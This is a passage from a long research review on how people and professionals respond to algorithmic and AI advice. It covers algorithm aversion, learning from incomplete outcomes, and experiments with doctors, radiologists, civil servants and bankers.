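| No biopsy | She learns nothing | She learns whether it was right |

An invented example shows how this can mislead her. Suppose she classifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones correctly. A better machine would classify 90% of each group correctly, and a worse one 70%. Suppose also that she has the better machine and trusts it, and that 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill. It recommends a biopsy for 90 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. She does all 180, and half turn out to be false alarms. She never confirms that the machine was right about the 810 healthy patients it cleared.

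Each correct alarm is weak evidence that the machine is the better one, because a worse machine would also have caught 70% of the ill patients. Each false alarm is stronger evidence against it, because a worse machine would raise false alarms three times as often. So her trust falls, although the machine is better than she is. Eventually she relies on her own judgment again and does some biopsies that the machine advised against. She would do 170 of these per 1,000 patients, and 162 would show that the machine was right. Her trust then recovers and the cycle repeats, so she keeps overruling the machine at times but never ignores it completely.

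If most patients are ill, the doctor can make the opposite mistake and keep trusting a machine that is less accurate than she is. Suppose she trusts the machine and 800 of every 1,000 patients are ill. She sees 560 correct alarms and 60 false ones, but not the 240 ill patients the machine missed. Her trust grows, and she may rely on the machine permanently. If there had been a run of false alarms early on, she could have lost enough trust to return to her own judgment. She would then have seen some of the misses and might have rejected the machine permanently. Two equally able doctors could therefore end up treating the same machine in opposite ways by chance.

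With these accuracy figures, the doctor keeps overruling a machine that is better than she is if fewer than about 33% of patients are ill, and can end up wrongly trusting one that is worse if more than about 65% are. She can make either mistake without distrusting machines at the outset. ESMT Berlin, de Véricourt and Gurkan's business school, presented the research as showing that people may systematically override an algorithm for reasons other than algorithm aversion. Under the strict definition, the doctor's overruling is not aversion, because she does not know that the machine is better.

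De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a doctor who gives the machine's errors too much weight, much as Dietvorst and colleagues suggested people do. In the example, if she counts each error two and a half times as heavily as she should, she will permanently reject the better machine when 10% of patients are ill. When 80% are ill, the same habit ensures that she eventually rejects the worse machine. Distrust is therefore harmful or useful depending on the machine and on which of its errors she sees.

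These failures occur only if outcomes are missing and the doctor also neglects what she could infer from patients she did not test. For example, if she and the machine agree that a patient is healthy, that is weak evidence that the machine is reliable. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who made full use of such evidence would eventually learn which machine she had. A doctor who learned the outcome for every patient would also find out. The model is therefore more persuasive as an account of professionals who forget about cases once they close them than of those who regularly review closed cases.

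In bail decisions, a judge sees the outcome only if she releases the defendant. The two models together therefore imply that fear of overruling the tool could also prevent learning. If a judge rarely dares to release anyone against the tool's advice, she rarely sees the cases that could show her that it is too harsh. With police risk scores, an attack may come to light whether or not the officer followed the score, but protection may prevent the predicted attack.

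### Telling the two models apart

The models make different predictions about what would happen if something in the workplace changed:

| Change | If overruling carries an extra loss | If professionals learn from incomplete outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation changes, but the information behind it does not | Decisions change | Decisions stay the same |
| Professionals no longer face blame for overruling | They overrule more, unless loss aversion is the cause | They overrule as often as before |
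| Professionals learn the outcome of every case | They still follow the tool too often | They eventually learn how good the tool is |

Researchers cannot test the extra-loss model with a deference rate alone, because almost any rate is consistent with some size of extra loss. They also need to know the professional's own estimate of the risk after seeing the recommendation. Suppose a judge detains defendants whose risk she puts at 0.40 if the tool recommends detention, but releases them if it doesn't. A difference in beliefs about the risk cannot explain this, because her estimate is the same in both cases. The model would lose support if judges applied the same threshold whatever the tool recommended, or if their decisions stayed the same when the recommendation changed but the prediction did not. Albright made the second comparison using Kentucky bail decisions.

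Evidence that professionals still misjudge a tool after learning the outcomes of a great many cases would count against the learning model. So would evidence that doctors come to trust the same machine equally in clinics with few and with many ill patients, because the model predicts that trust depends on how common the condition is. The model also cannot explain why a professional would defer heavily from the first day, unless she already had a high opinion of the tool.

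Neither model explains one result from Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment. When the AI advised on every decision, participants who considered themselves expert accepted less of its advice over time. The advice was always sound, and they never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so they can't have been reacting to its mistakes. There was also no sign that the downsides of overruling it had shrunk. If weighing advice is tiring, some professionals may stop paying attention to a tool whatever they believe about its accuracy.

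## Experiments on choosing an algorithm after seeing its mistakes

If people judge a tool by the errors they happen to see, showing them its errors should change whether they use it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in five experiments with about 2,400 participants, who chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's.

### The 2015 experiments

In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They forecast how successful real business school (MBA) students had been compared with their classmates, using application data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. They read that analysts had built a model from the same kinds of data on hundreds of past students. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four conditions:

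- In the control condition, participants saw no forecasts.
- In the human condition, they made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- In the model condition, they saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the right answer.
- In the model-and-human condition, they made 15 forecasts and after each saw their own forecast, the model's and the right answer.

Next, all participants chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. They made one choice for all ten, before seeing any of the model's forecasts for them. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned them $1.

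The second experiment put all 206 participants in the model-and-human condition and varied how the bonus worked. Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, gave people a different task, which was ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, based on five facts such as population and number of major airports. These participants saw or made ten practice forecasts and then chose the source of a single paid forecast. In the last experiment, 354 people in the laboratory chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant.

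The model predicted better than the humans in both tasks. Its forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the MBA outcomes, compared with .16 for the humans, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the airline task the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the humans, and the humans' average error was nearly twice the model's. But MBA success was hard to predict, and even the model missed by about 22 percentiles on average. Fewer than one in five of its forecasts came within 5 percentiles. Choosing the model over the human would have earned participants in the first experiment about 40 cents more, out of a possible $10.

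In all four experiments that compared conditions, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human. The published test statistics imply roughly the following falls in the share choosing the model, compared with participants who had not seen it perform:

| Task | Alternative to the model | Fall among all who saw both forecasters | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
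|---|---|---:|---:|
| MBA students | Own forecasts | 40 points | 33 points |
| Airline passengers, first experiment | Own forecasts | 13 points | 10 points (not significant) |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | Own forecasts | 15 points | 12 points |
| MBA students | Another participant's forecasts | 24 points | 17 points |

The last column is the relevant one for algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because those participants had evidence that the model was more accurate. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters across the five experiments, 610 (83%) had seen the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four comparisons.

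The effect was much smaller in the airline task, where the model's advantage was most obvious. This may be because a large enough advantage outweighs the errors, although the tasks also differed in their participants and in how many forecasts the choice covered. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment partly because some similar studies conducted before the first experiment had produced weaker results.

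### What participants learned from the errors

Seeing the model's errors made people's beliefs about it more accurate. In the first experiment, control participants guessed that 47% of its forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, and those who had seen both forecasters guessed 37%. The correct figure was about 18%, so even participants who had seen its errors overestimated its accuracy.

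Participants overrated themselves even more. They guessed that between 27% and 37% of their own forecasts would be that close, depending on the condition, but only about 14% were. Experience therefore corrected much of their overconfidence in the model but less of their overconfidence in themselves. The confidence ratings collected by Dietvorst and colleagues follow the same pattern. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Both groups rated their confidence in their own forecasts at about 2.6.

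After seeing the model make errors, people were no longer more confident in it than in the human, but had about equal confidence in both. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. The preference for human judgment worked partly as a tie-breaker, which mattered only once the model no longer seemed clearly better.

Some earlier writers had suggested that people reject algorithms because they think only a human might get a forecast exactly right. The airline experiments count against this, because participants in every condition thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast than they were. Among participants in the larger experiment who thought this, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had seen it perform and make mistakes.

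Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Bharti, which suggests that people will risk a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one, especially when outcomes are uncertain. This is compatible with the finding on airline traffic, since airline traffic is fairly predictable. The preference could matter more in forecasting something less predictable, such as future violence.

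People can also reject a model because they are confident in themselves, whatever they think of the model's errors. In the second experiment, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5. They chose the model less often than the other participants did. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in their own forecasts.

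### People who have seen no errors

Logg and colleagues reused the airline materials without showing participants how anyone had performed. In this version, 88% of participants chose the model over another person's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. People in these experiments therefore did not start out averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues also note that participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' control conditions either favoured the model or were about evenly split.

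The same researchers tested advice on matters that seem less suited to calculation. In each experiment, participants received identical advice but were told it came from either an algorithm or other people. When they forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the advice a weight of 0.37 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if they thought it came from people. When they predicted how attractive one person would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the second result, and those researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

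But people who appreciate an algorithm may still make poor use of it. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person chosen at random from the same group. They should have adopted the algorithm's estimate almost completely, but they gave it an average weight of 0.34. They gave the single person's guess an average weight of 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been appropriate.

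Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals with forecasting experience and 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed a man's weight and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union by a certain date. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

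This comparison has limits. The professionals volunteered through email lists, and all but three were men, so they differed from the public in more than experience. There were only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened, so anyone who ignored it was better off. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that professionals follow algorithms at work simply because they are more deferential than other people. In this experiment no employer had told them to use the advice, and their only reward was a better chance of winning an iPad.

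Surveys also suggest that many professionals don't use algorithms when they are free to choose. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey by Vrieze and Grove in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions. The others were not necessarily averse to algorithms, since some may never have had a suitable one, and the survey doesn't show that errors put them off.

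### Which errors drive people away

Participants in the 2015 experiments saw a model that was usually somewhat wrong, so those experiments can't show whether all errors matter equally. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied errors that even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. For example, a valuation model might price a large house in a good area below a garage.

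Müller-Trede and colleagues ran four experiments. In one, participants estimated quantities and could use a predictive model. In another, they solved reasoning problems and could use a large language model. In both, participants avoided the algorithm more after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. Blatant mistakes also seemed to contribute to the aversion the researchers found when they repeated an influential earlier study.

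Dietvorst and colleagues' participants expected the model to be better than a human at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake would be especially surprising. This could help explain why an algorithm that is more accurate on average loses support. If people judge a model mainly by its obvious mistakes, one that makes many small errors but no obvious ones could keep their trust better than a more accurate model that occasionally makes an obvious one.

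People avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm, which challenges the idea that people forgive human errors more readily. The 2015 results are partly consistent with this finding. When participants chose between the model and a stranger, seeing the stranger's errors reduced their confidence in the stranger. In the other experiments, participants chose between the model and themselves, and people may excuse their own mistakes more easily than anyone else's.

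Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, also found little sign that people hold failures against AI in particular. They showed 900 participants identical records of eight successes and failures, attributed to stock market predictions by an AI, predictions by a human or rolls of dice. Participants then decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. A better record made them more willing to do so, with the largest effect for the human, a smaller one for the AI and the smallest for the dice. If people learned more from an AI's failures than from a human's, the AI's record should have mattered more than the human's.

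In a second stage, Herold and colleagues told participants that they had done well or badly so far, then let them choose between an AI and a human for a final round. Participants' responses to this feedback did not differ by whether they had been following the AI or the human. However, they were judging someone else's record and never chose between an algorithm and their own judgment, a choice in which self-confidence would matter.

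### When the algorithm is the usual decision-maker

People might also judge an algorithm's errors more harshly because it is the newer method. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this with two invented cases and 1,199 online participants. In the first, a college tested its screening method, either a human officer or an algorithm, on 100 past applications. The method missed 16 of the 30 applicants who had gone on to fail to graduate. In the second, a manufacturer tested 100 loudspeakers, and either a human or an algorithm missed 12 of the 30 faulty ones.

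Half the participants read that humans were the conventional choice for the job, and half read that algorithms were. The conventional choice had been in place for ten years, was used by 85% of the field and was essential to the organisation. Participants then said whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future. The table shows the share who chose whichever had just made the errors.

| Case | Conventional choice | Chose a human after human errors | Chose an algorithm after algorithmic errors |
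|---|---|---:|---:|
| College admissions | Human | 55.5% | 10.8% |
| College admissions | Algorithm | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeaker testing | Human | 48.3% | 6.0% |
| Loudspeaker testing | Algorithm | 7.2% | 30.7% |

Making the algorithm the conventional choice removed the bias against it in the first case and reversed that bias in the second. In college admissions, this was mostly because people became less forgiving of the human. Even when the algorithm was conventional, fewer than a third of participants wanted to keep an algorithm that had made a mistake.

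The bias persisted more in judgments of how serious the errors were. In the admissions case, participants rated the algorithm's errors 0.78 points more serious than the human's on a six-point scale when using humans was conventional, and 0.31 points when using algorithms was. In the loudspeaker case, the difference fell from 0.69 to 0.23. People may therefore think worse of an algorithm for its errors and still be reluctant to replace it.

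This result is relevant to the many professionals whose tools are already standard where they work. But Tariq and colleagues changed three things at once, so a participant might have kept an erring algorithm because it was familiar, or because the description implied that replacing it would be disruptive. The researchers also asked about future policy, whereas a caseworker must decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. Participants never learned which decision-maker was more accurate, so the experiment measures harsher reactions to errors, not aversion in the strict sense.

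### How large and how general aversion is now

Two meta-analyses suggest that aversion is modest on average and varies a great deal. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that people responded slightly more favourably to humans than to AI on average. The average Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual responses, was −0.21. If responses follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to an AI about 56% of the time.

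Results vary widely around the average. The tables in *Descriptive Statistics* give a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the effect expected in a new study, which includes both strong aversion and strong appreciation. The average effect was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Since the studies end in 2023, they provide little evidence about people who now use AI every day.

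Few of these results concern aversion in the strict sense. Of the 440, 275 had no information on how the AI's performance compared with the human's, and in another 28 the AI was worse. When the two performed equally well, the average was −0.23. When the AI was better, the average was −0.11, which could be due to chance, but this is based on only 35 results.

The other meta-analysis covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). Its authors, Qin, Lu and colleagues, argue that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they prefer humans. In a supplement to the article, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, they divide tasks at the median on both dimensions:

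| AI's perceived capability | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average d |
|---|---|---:|
| High | Low | 0.20 |
| High | High | −0.36 |
| Low | High | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 |

The theory predicts that people will often resist AI in decisions about crime or child welfare, where individual circumstances seem to matter a lot. Zehnle and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The average was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, against −0.12 in operations and management. So lay resistance is stronger than average in the fields where police officers and caseworkers use risk scores. But most of these studies measured how people feel about AI making decisions, not how professionals use it.

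The AI's role also seems to matter. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and only −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. A risk score that leaves the final decision to an officer is closer to the second case. Some of the apparent contradiction between aversion and compliance may therefore come from comparing how people react to AI that replaces a person with how they use AI that advises one.

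The two meta-analyses disagree on some points, including attitudes to robots. Qin and colleagues report more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots, at −0.83, though from only 13 results. Such averages evidently depend on which studies each team included. Both teams, however, found signs that people are less favourable to AI in their behaviour than in their stated opinions. In Zehnle and colleagues' most recent group of studies, the average was about zero for judgments of qualities such as competence, but −0.19 for behaviour.

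Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about professionals at work. Only 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results came from field settings, and their tables have no category for people who do the task for a living. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the average effect was slightly larger in the field (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21). The difference is too uncertain to support a conclusion in either direction.

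Qin and colleagues' supplement lists more than 80 articles. Judging by the titles, most are about consumers, patients, job applicants, news readers or members of the public. One is about whether teachers take advice from computer models, and Logg and colleagues' article includes the national security professionals. A few others involve employees, but mostly as people whom an algorithm schedules or manages.

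### Could hidden errors explain deference at work?

Dietvorst and colleagues predicted that people would be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they did not see. This would explain the difference between the laboratory and the workplace if professionals rarely found out that a tool had been wrong. Logg and colleagues point out that the accuracy of some forecasts becomes clear only after years, and that an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The learning model discussed earlier implies that a professional who rarely sees a tool's errors could keep trusting a poor one.

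The experiments support part of this explanation. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's results or not, so the difference in their choices must come from what they saw. But those who saw the results saw them one case at a time, so the experiments don't separate the effect of watching individual errors from that of learning how accurate the model is overall. The researchers also didn't vary how long participants waited for the results. The experiments therefore can't show how a professional would react to an error that came to light two years later, among hundreds of other cases.

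Hidden errors also don't seem enough to explain a deference rate of 77% to 90%, which may be the range for Spanish police officers. A third of Logg and colleagues' participants preferred their own estimate to the model's without having seen the model make any mistakes. Those who received advice usually moved less than halfway towards it. How far people move towards advice is not the same as how often they defer to it, because a small change in an estimate can change a yes-or-no decision. Still, one would expect a lower deference rate if officers behaved like people who had seen no errors.

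Professionals can also recognise some errors before they know the outcome. An officer who has just heard a credible death threat may see at once that a low risk score is wrong. If blatant mistakes are the ones that make people stop using a tool, professionals could lose trust in it even when they never learn how their cases ended. They should also notice more of these mistakes than lay people, because they know more about the work. Not seeing outcomes therefore better explains why professionals tolerate plausible errors than why they tolerate absurd ones.

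How people respond to an algorithm's errors also depends on their options. Participants in the 2015 experiments could drop the model for all the remaining forecasts and lose at most a few dollars. They had no superior who expected them to use it and no client who might suffer. Their choice was also all or nothing, and Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people chose an imperfect algorithm more often if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. A police officer who stops trusting a required risk score usually cannot stop receiving it. She can only overrule it case by case, and may have to justify herself each time. If she keeps accepting the scores, that does not show that she missed the errors or forgave them.

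## Experiments in which professionals receive advice on each case

Researchers have given pathologists, endoscopists, civil servants, bankers and other professionals advice on one case after another. These experiments come closer to a police officer's situation. In most of them, no employer endorsed the advice and mistakes could not harm patients or clients. If professionals followed advice too readily even then, there would be less need to explain compliance by workplace pressures.

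### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in each image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants judged 20 images alone, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

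Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one common test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), participants who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of 25%, matching the AI. In another 29, participants switched from wrong to right with the AI's help. By this measure, switching to the AI's side introduced slightly more mistakes than it corrected. But the average error of the estimates fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

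The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it understates how often participants abandoned a right judgment when wrong advice contradicted it. If wrong advice had contradicted a right judgment in a quarter of the assessments, for example, participants would have followed it in 27% of those. The figure also doesn't measure how often they rejected good advice, although Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first estimate.

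The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In their statistical model of the final estimate, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55. This probably overstates the AI's influence. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, give somewhat different answers anyway, and both the second answer and the AI's figure tend to follow the true percentage. The model could therefore give the AI some weight even if participants had ignored it. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the apparent influence was real.

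### Endoscopists looking for early cancer

The counts are more complete in an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes and can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the diagnoses of 22 endoscopists from 12 centres, who looked for cancer or precancerous tissue in videos of patients with the condition. The table compares their diagnoses with and without the AI's output.

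| Diagnosis without AI | AI's diagnosis | Decisions | Diagnosis with AI right | Diagnosis with AI wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 | 154 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 | 79 |

When the AI was right, the endoscopists corrected a wrong diagnosis 36% of the time, only slightly more often than they gave up a right diagnosis when the AI was wrong (29%). Overall, they gave way to the AI 34% of the time, close to the 29% in the mostly lay data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

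This caution was a mistake on average, because the AI was right in 77% of these disagreements. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69% to 74% with the AI's help, but it would have reached 85% if they had always followed the AI.

The paper's abstract reports that endoscopists disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases. That is a share of all decisions, including the majority in which they had no reason to change their minds, so it understates how often they rejected correct guidance when they did have a reason. The abstract also states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the table shows 31 out of 710, or about 4%.

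General distrust doesn't seem to explain the rejections. The 16 endoscopists who completed a survey rated the AI's predictions fairly trustworthy, at 3.8 out of 5 for harmless cases and 3.4 for cancerous or precancerous ones. In interviews, participants often couldn't say specifically why they disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". As with the mostly lay participants, this underuse of good advice isn't necessarily algorithm aversion.

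### When the advice comes first

Professionals who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway with advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

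| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment doesn't give a deference rate, because nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated these mammograms alone. But one can estimate an upper limit by assuming that the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult and that correct suggestions did not make anyone less accurate. The inexperienced radiologists would then have rated at most 79.7% correctly without help, so wrong suggestions would have reduced their correct ratings by at most three-quarters. For the very experienced, the reduction would be at most 45%. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated only 60% correctly alone, their reduction would still be two-thirds.

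These losses are much larger than the endoscopists'. The radiologists saw the suggestion from the start and had just watched the system get ten cases right in a row, and either could have made them trust it. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the order matters. But it is consistent with the earlier finding that people who decide first are less likely to follow mistaken recommendations.

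Physicians may also err when consulting the advice is optional. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers offered half the physicians unaltered suggestions and the other half suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the suggestions.

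Physicians in the group with planted errors named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Their diagnostic reasoning scores, which also covered the evidence they cited and the next steps they proposed, averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9%. Only half of the cases contained errors. If those errors did not affect physicians' answers on the other cases, the 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses implies a gap of about 29 points on the cases with errors.

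Part of the gap may arise because the comparison group received good advice on the same cases, so wrong suggestions did not necessarily overturn 29% of the diagnoses. The physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the suggestions, and no group worked without AI. The trial shows that training did not protect physicians from bad advice, but not how often they would have rejected good advice.

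Another trial suggests that professionals often fail to benefit from a model's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model and the rest only conventional resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. The physicians may have rejected the model's good answers or asked questions that did not produce them.

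### Civil servants, recruiters and bankers

Outside medicine, most professionals in these experiments overruled the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a score for potential and a short written evaluation by a personnel officer. The score was described as 95% accurate, but the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow.

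When participants believed that an algorithm had produced the score, only 11.5% in the first experiment and 10.8% in the second let the lowest-scoring teacher go. In the third experiment, 4.8% of the civil servants did so, compared with 8.6% when the score came from human experts. The participants saw the scores before judging the teachers, so people do not always follow advice that they receive before forming their own judgment. These participants had a plain written statement that contradicted the score, whereas the radiologists had to find the contrary evidence in an image.

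The scenario had no right answer, so these choices can't be judged good or bad. If the score was 95% accurate, most participants used it too little. But they did not know how accurate the personnel officer was, and may reasonably have trusted someone who had evaluated the teachers more fully.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent let that teacher go.

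| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

For citizens, the figures for both sources combined were 8.6% for the Dutch surname and 12.3% for the Moroccan one. This difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Most of the difference came from participants who believed the advice was human. The pattern was reversed among civil servants.

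Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal mainly to a scandal that had just brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. The civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, since a panel linked to the government had invited them. Either way, the experiments provide little evidence that professionals follow algorithms selectively, and no evidence that they generally defer to algorithms.

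In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on decisions closer to their own work. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

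About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from an AI, along with how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade. Some of them were given an AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest were given one that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and their instructions warned that relying on it could lead to discrimination.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant was two grades ahead of the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades, but on average those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

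The professionals underused the grades, which Gaudeul and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. But the professionals received no feedback on whether the AI's choices or their own were better, and some later complained about this. Without evidence that the AI was more accurate, their choices don't amount to aversion in the strict sense.

Weak advice still affected who was chosen overall. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory one favoured men. An AI can therefore change the overall pattern of decisions even if professionals rarely seem to follow its advice in individual cases.

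Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI. A banker who prefers German applicants will often agree with an AI that also prefers them, without being persuaded by it.

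### Why experience can help or hurt

Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. But following advice less often is not a fault in someone whose own judgment is better, because she has less to gain from it. Whether experts' resistance is a fault depends on whether they are better at rejecting bad advice or simply reject more advice, good and bad.

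The results for radiologists support the more favourable view. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, and did no worse when the suggestions were right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

Experience had no such benefit among the endoscopists. Those classed as experts kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. After wrong advice, both groups gave up a similar share of their right diagnoses (28% and 29%). The experts were only slightly more accurate without AI (71% against 68%), which hardly justifies giving so little weight to an AI that was right 85% of the time. However, the differences between the groups are based on few decisions and could be due to chance.

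In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues divided participants into four bands by years of experience. Reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each more experienced band. This doesn't show whether the experienced pathologists were ignoring good advice or bad. Experience may not protect people from wrong advice, since in the Swedish ear-infection experiment the most experienced physicians lost about as much accuracy to it as the students did.

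In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury offer a way to reconcile such results. They argue that experience makes people better at judging advice but also more averse to taking it. This ability grows quickly at first and then levels off, while aversion is strongest among the most experienced. People with moderate experience should therefore benefit most from an algorithm.

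Suppose that a tool gives the right answer to 90 of 100 problems, and that anyone who rejects a right answer then gets the problem wrong. A worker with moderate experience corrects 6 of the tool's 10 errors but rejects 5 of its right answers, so she gets 91 problems right. A more experienced colleague corrects 8 of the errors but gets only 78 problems right, because he also rejects 20 right answers.

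Allen and Choudhury tested the idea with 154 IT support staff at a large Indian technology company, who had up to 15 years of experience. Staff solved four technical problems by their usual method and, in most cases, the same four with a new tool. The tool searched about 7,000 sets of instructions, listed the most likely ones and carried out the one the worker chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but the staff did not know this. They did not have to propose their own solution before seeing the list.

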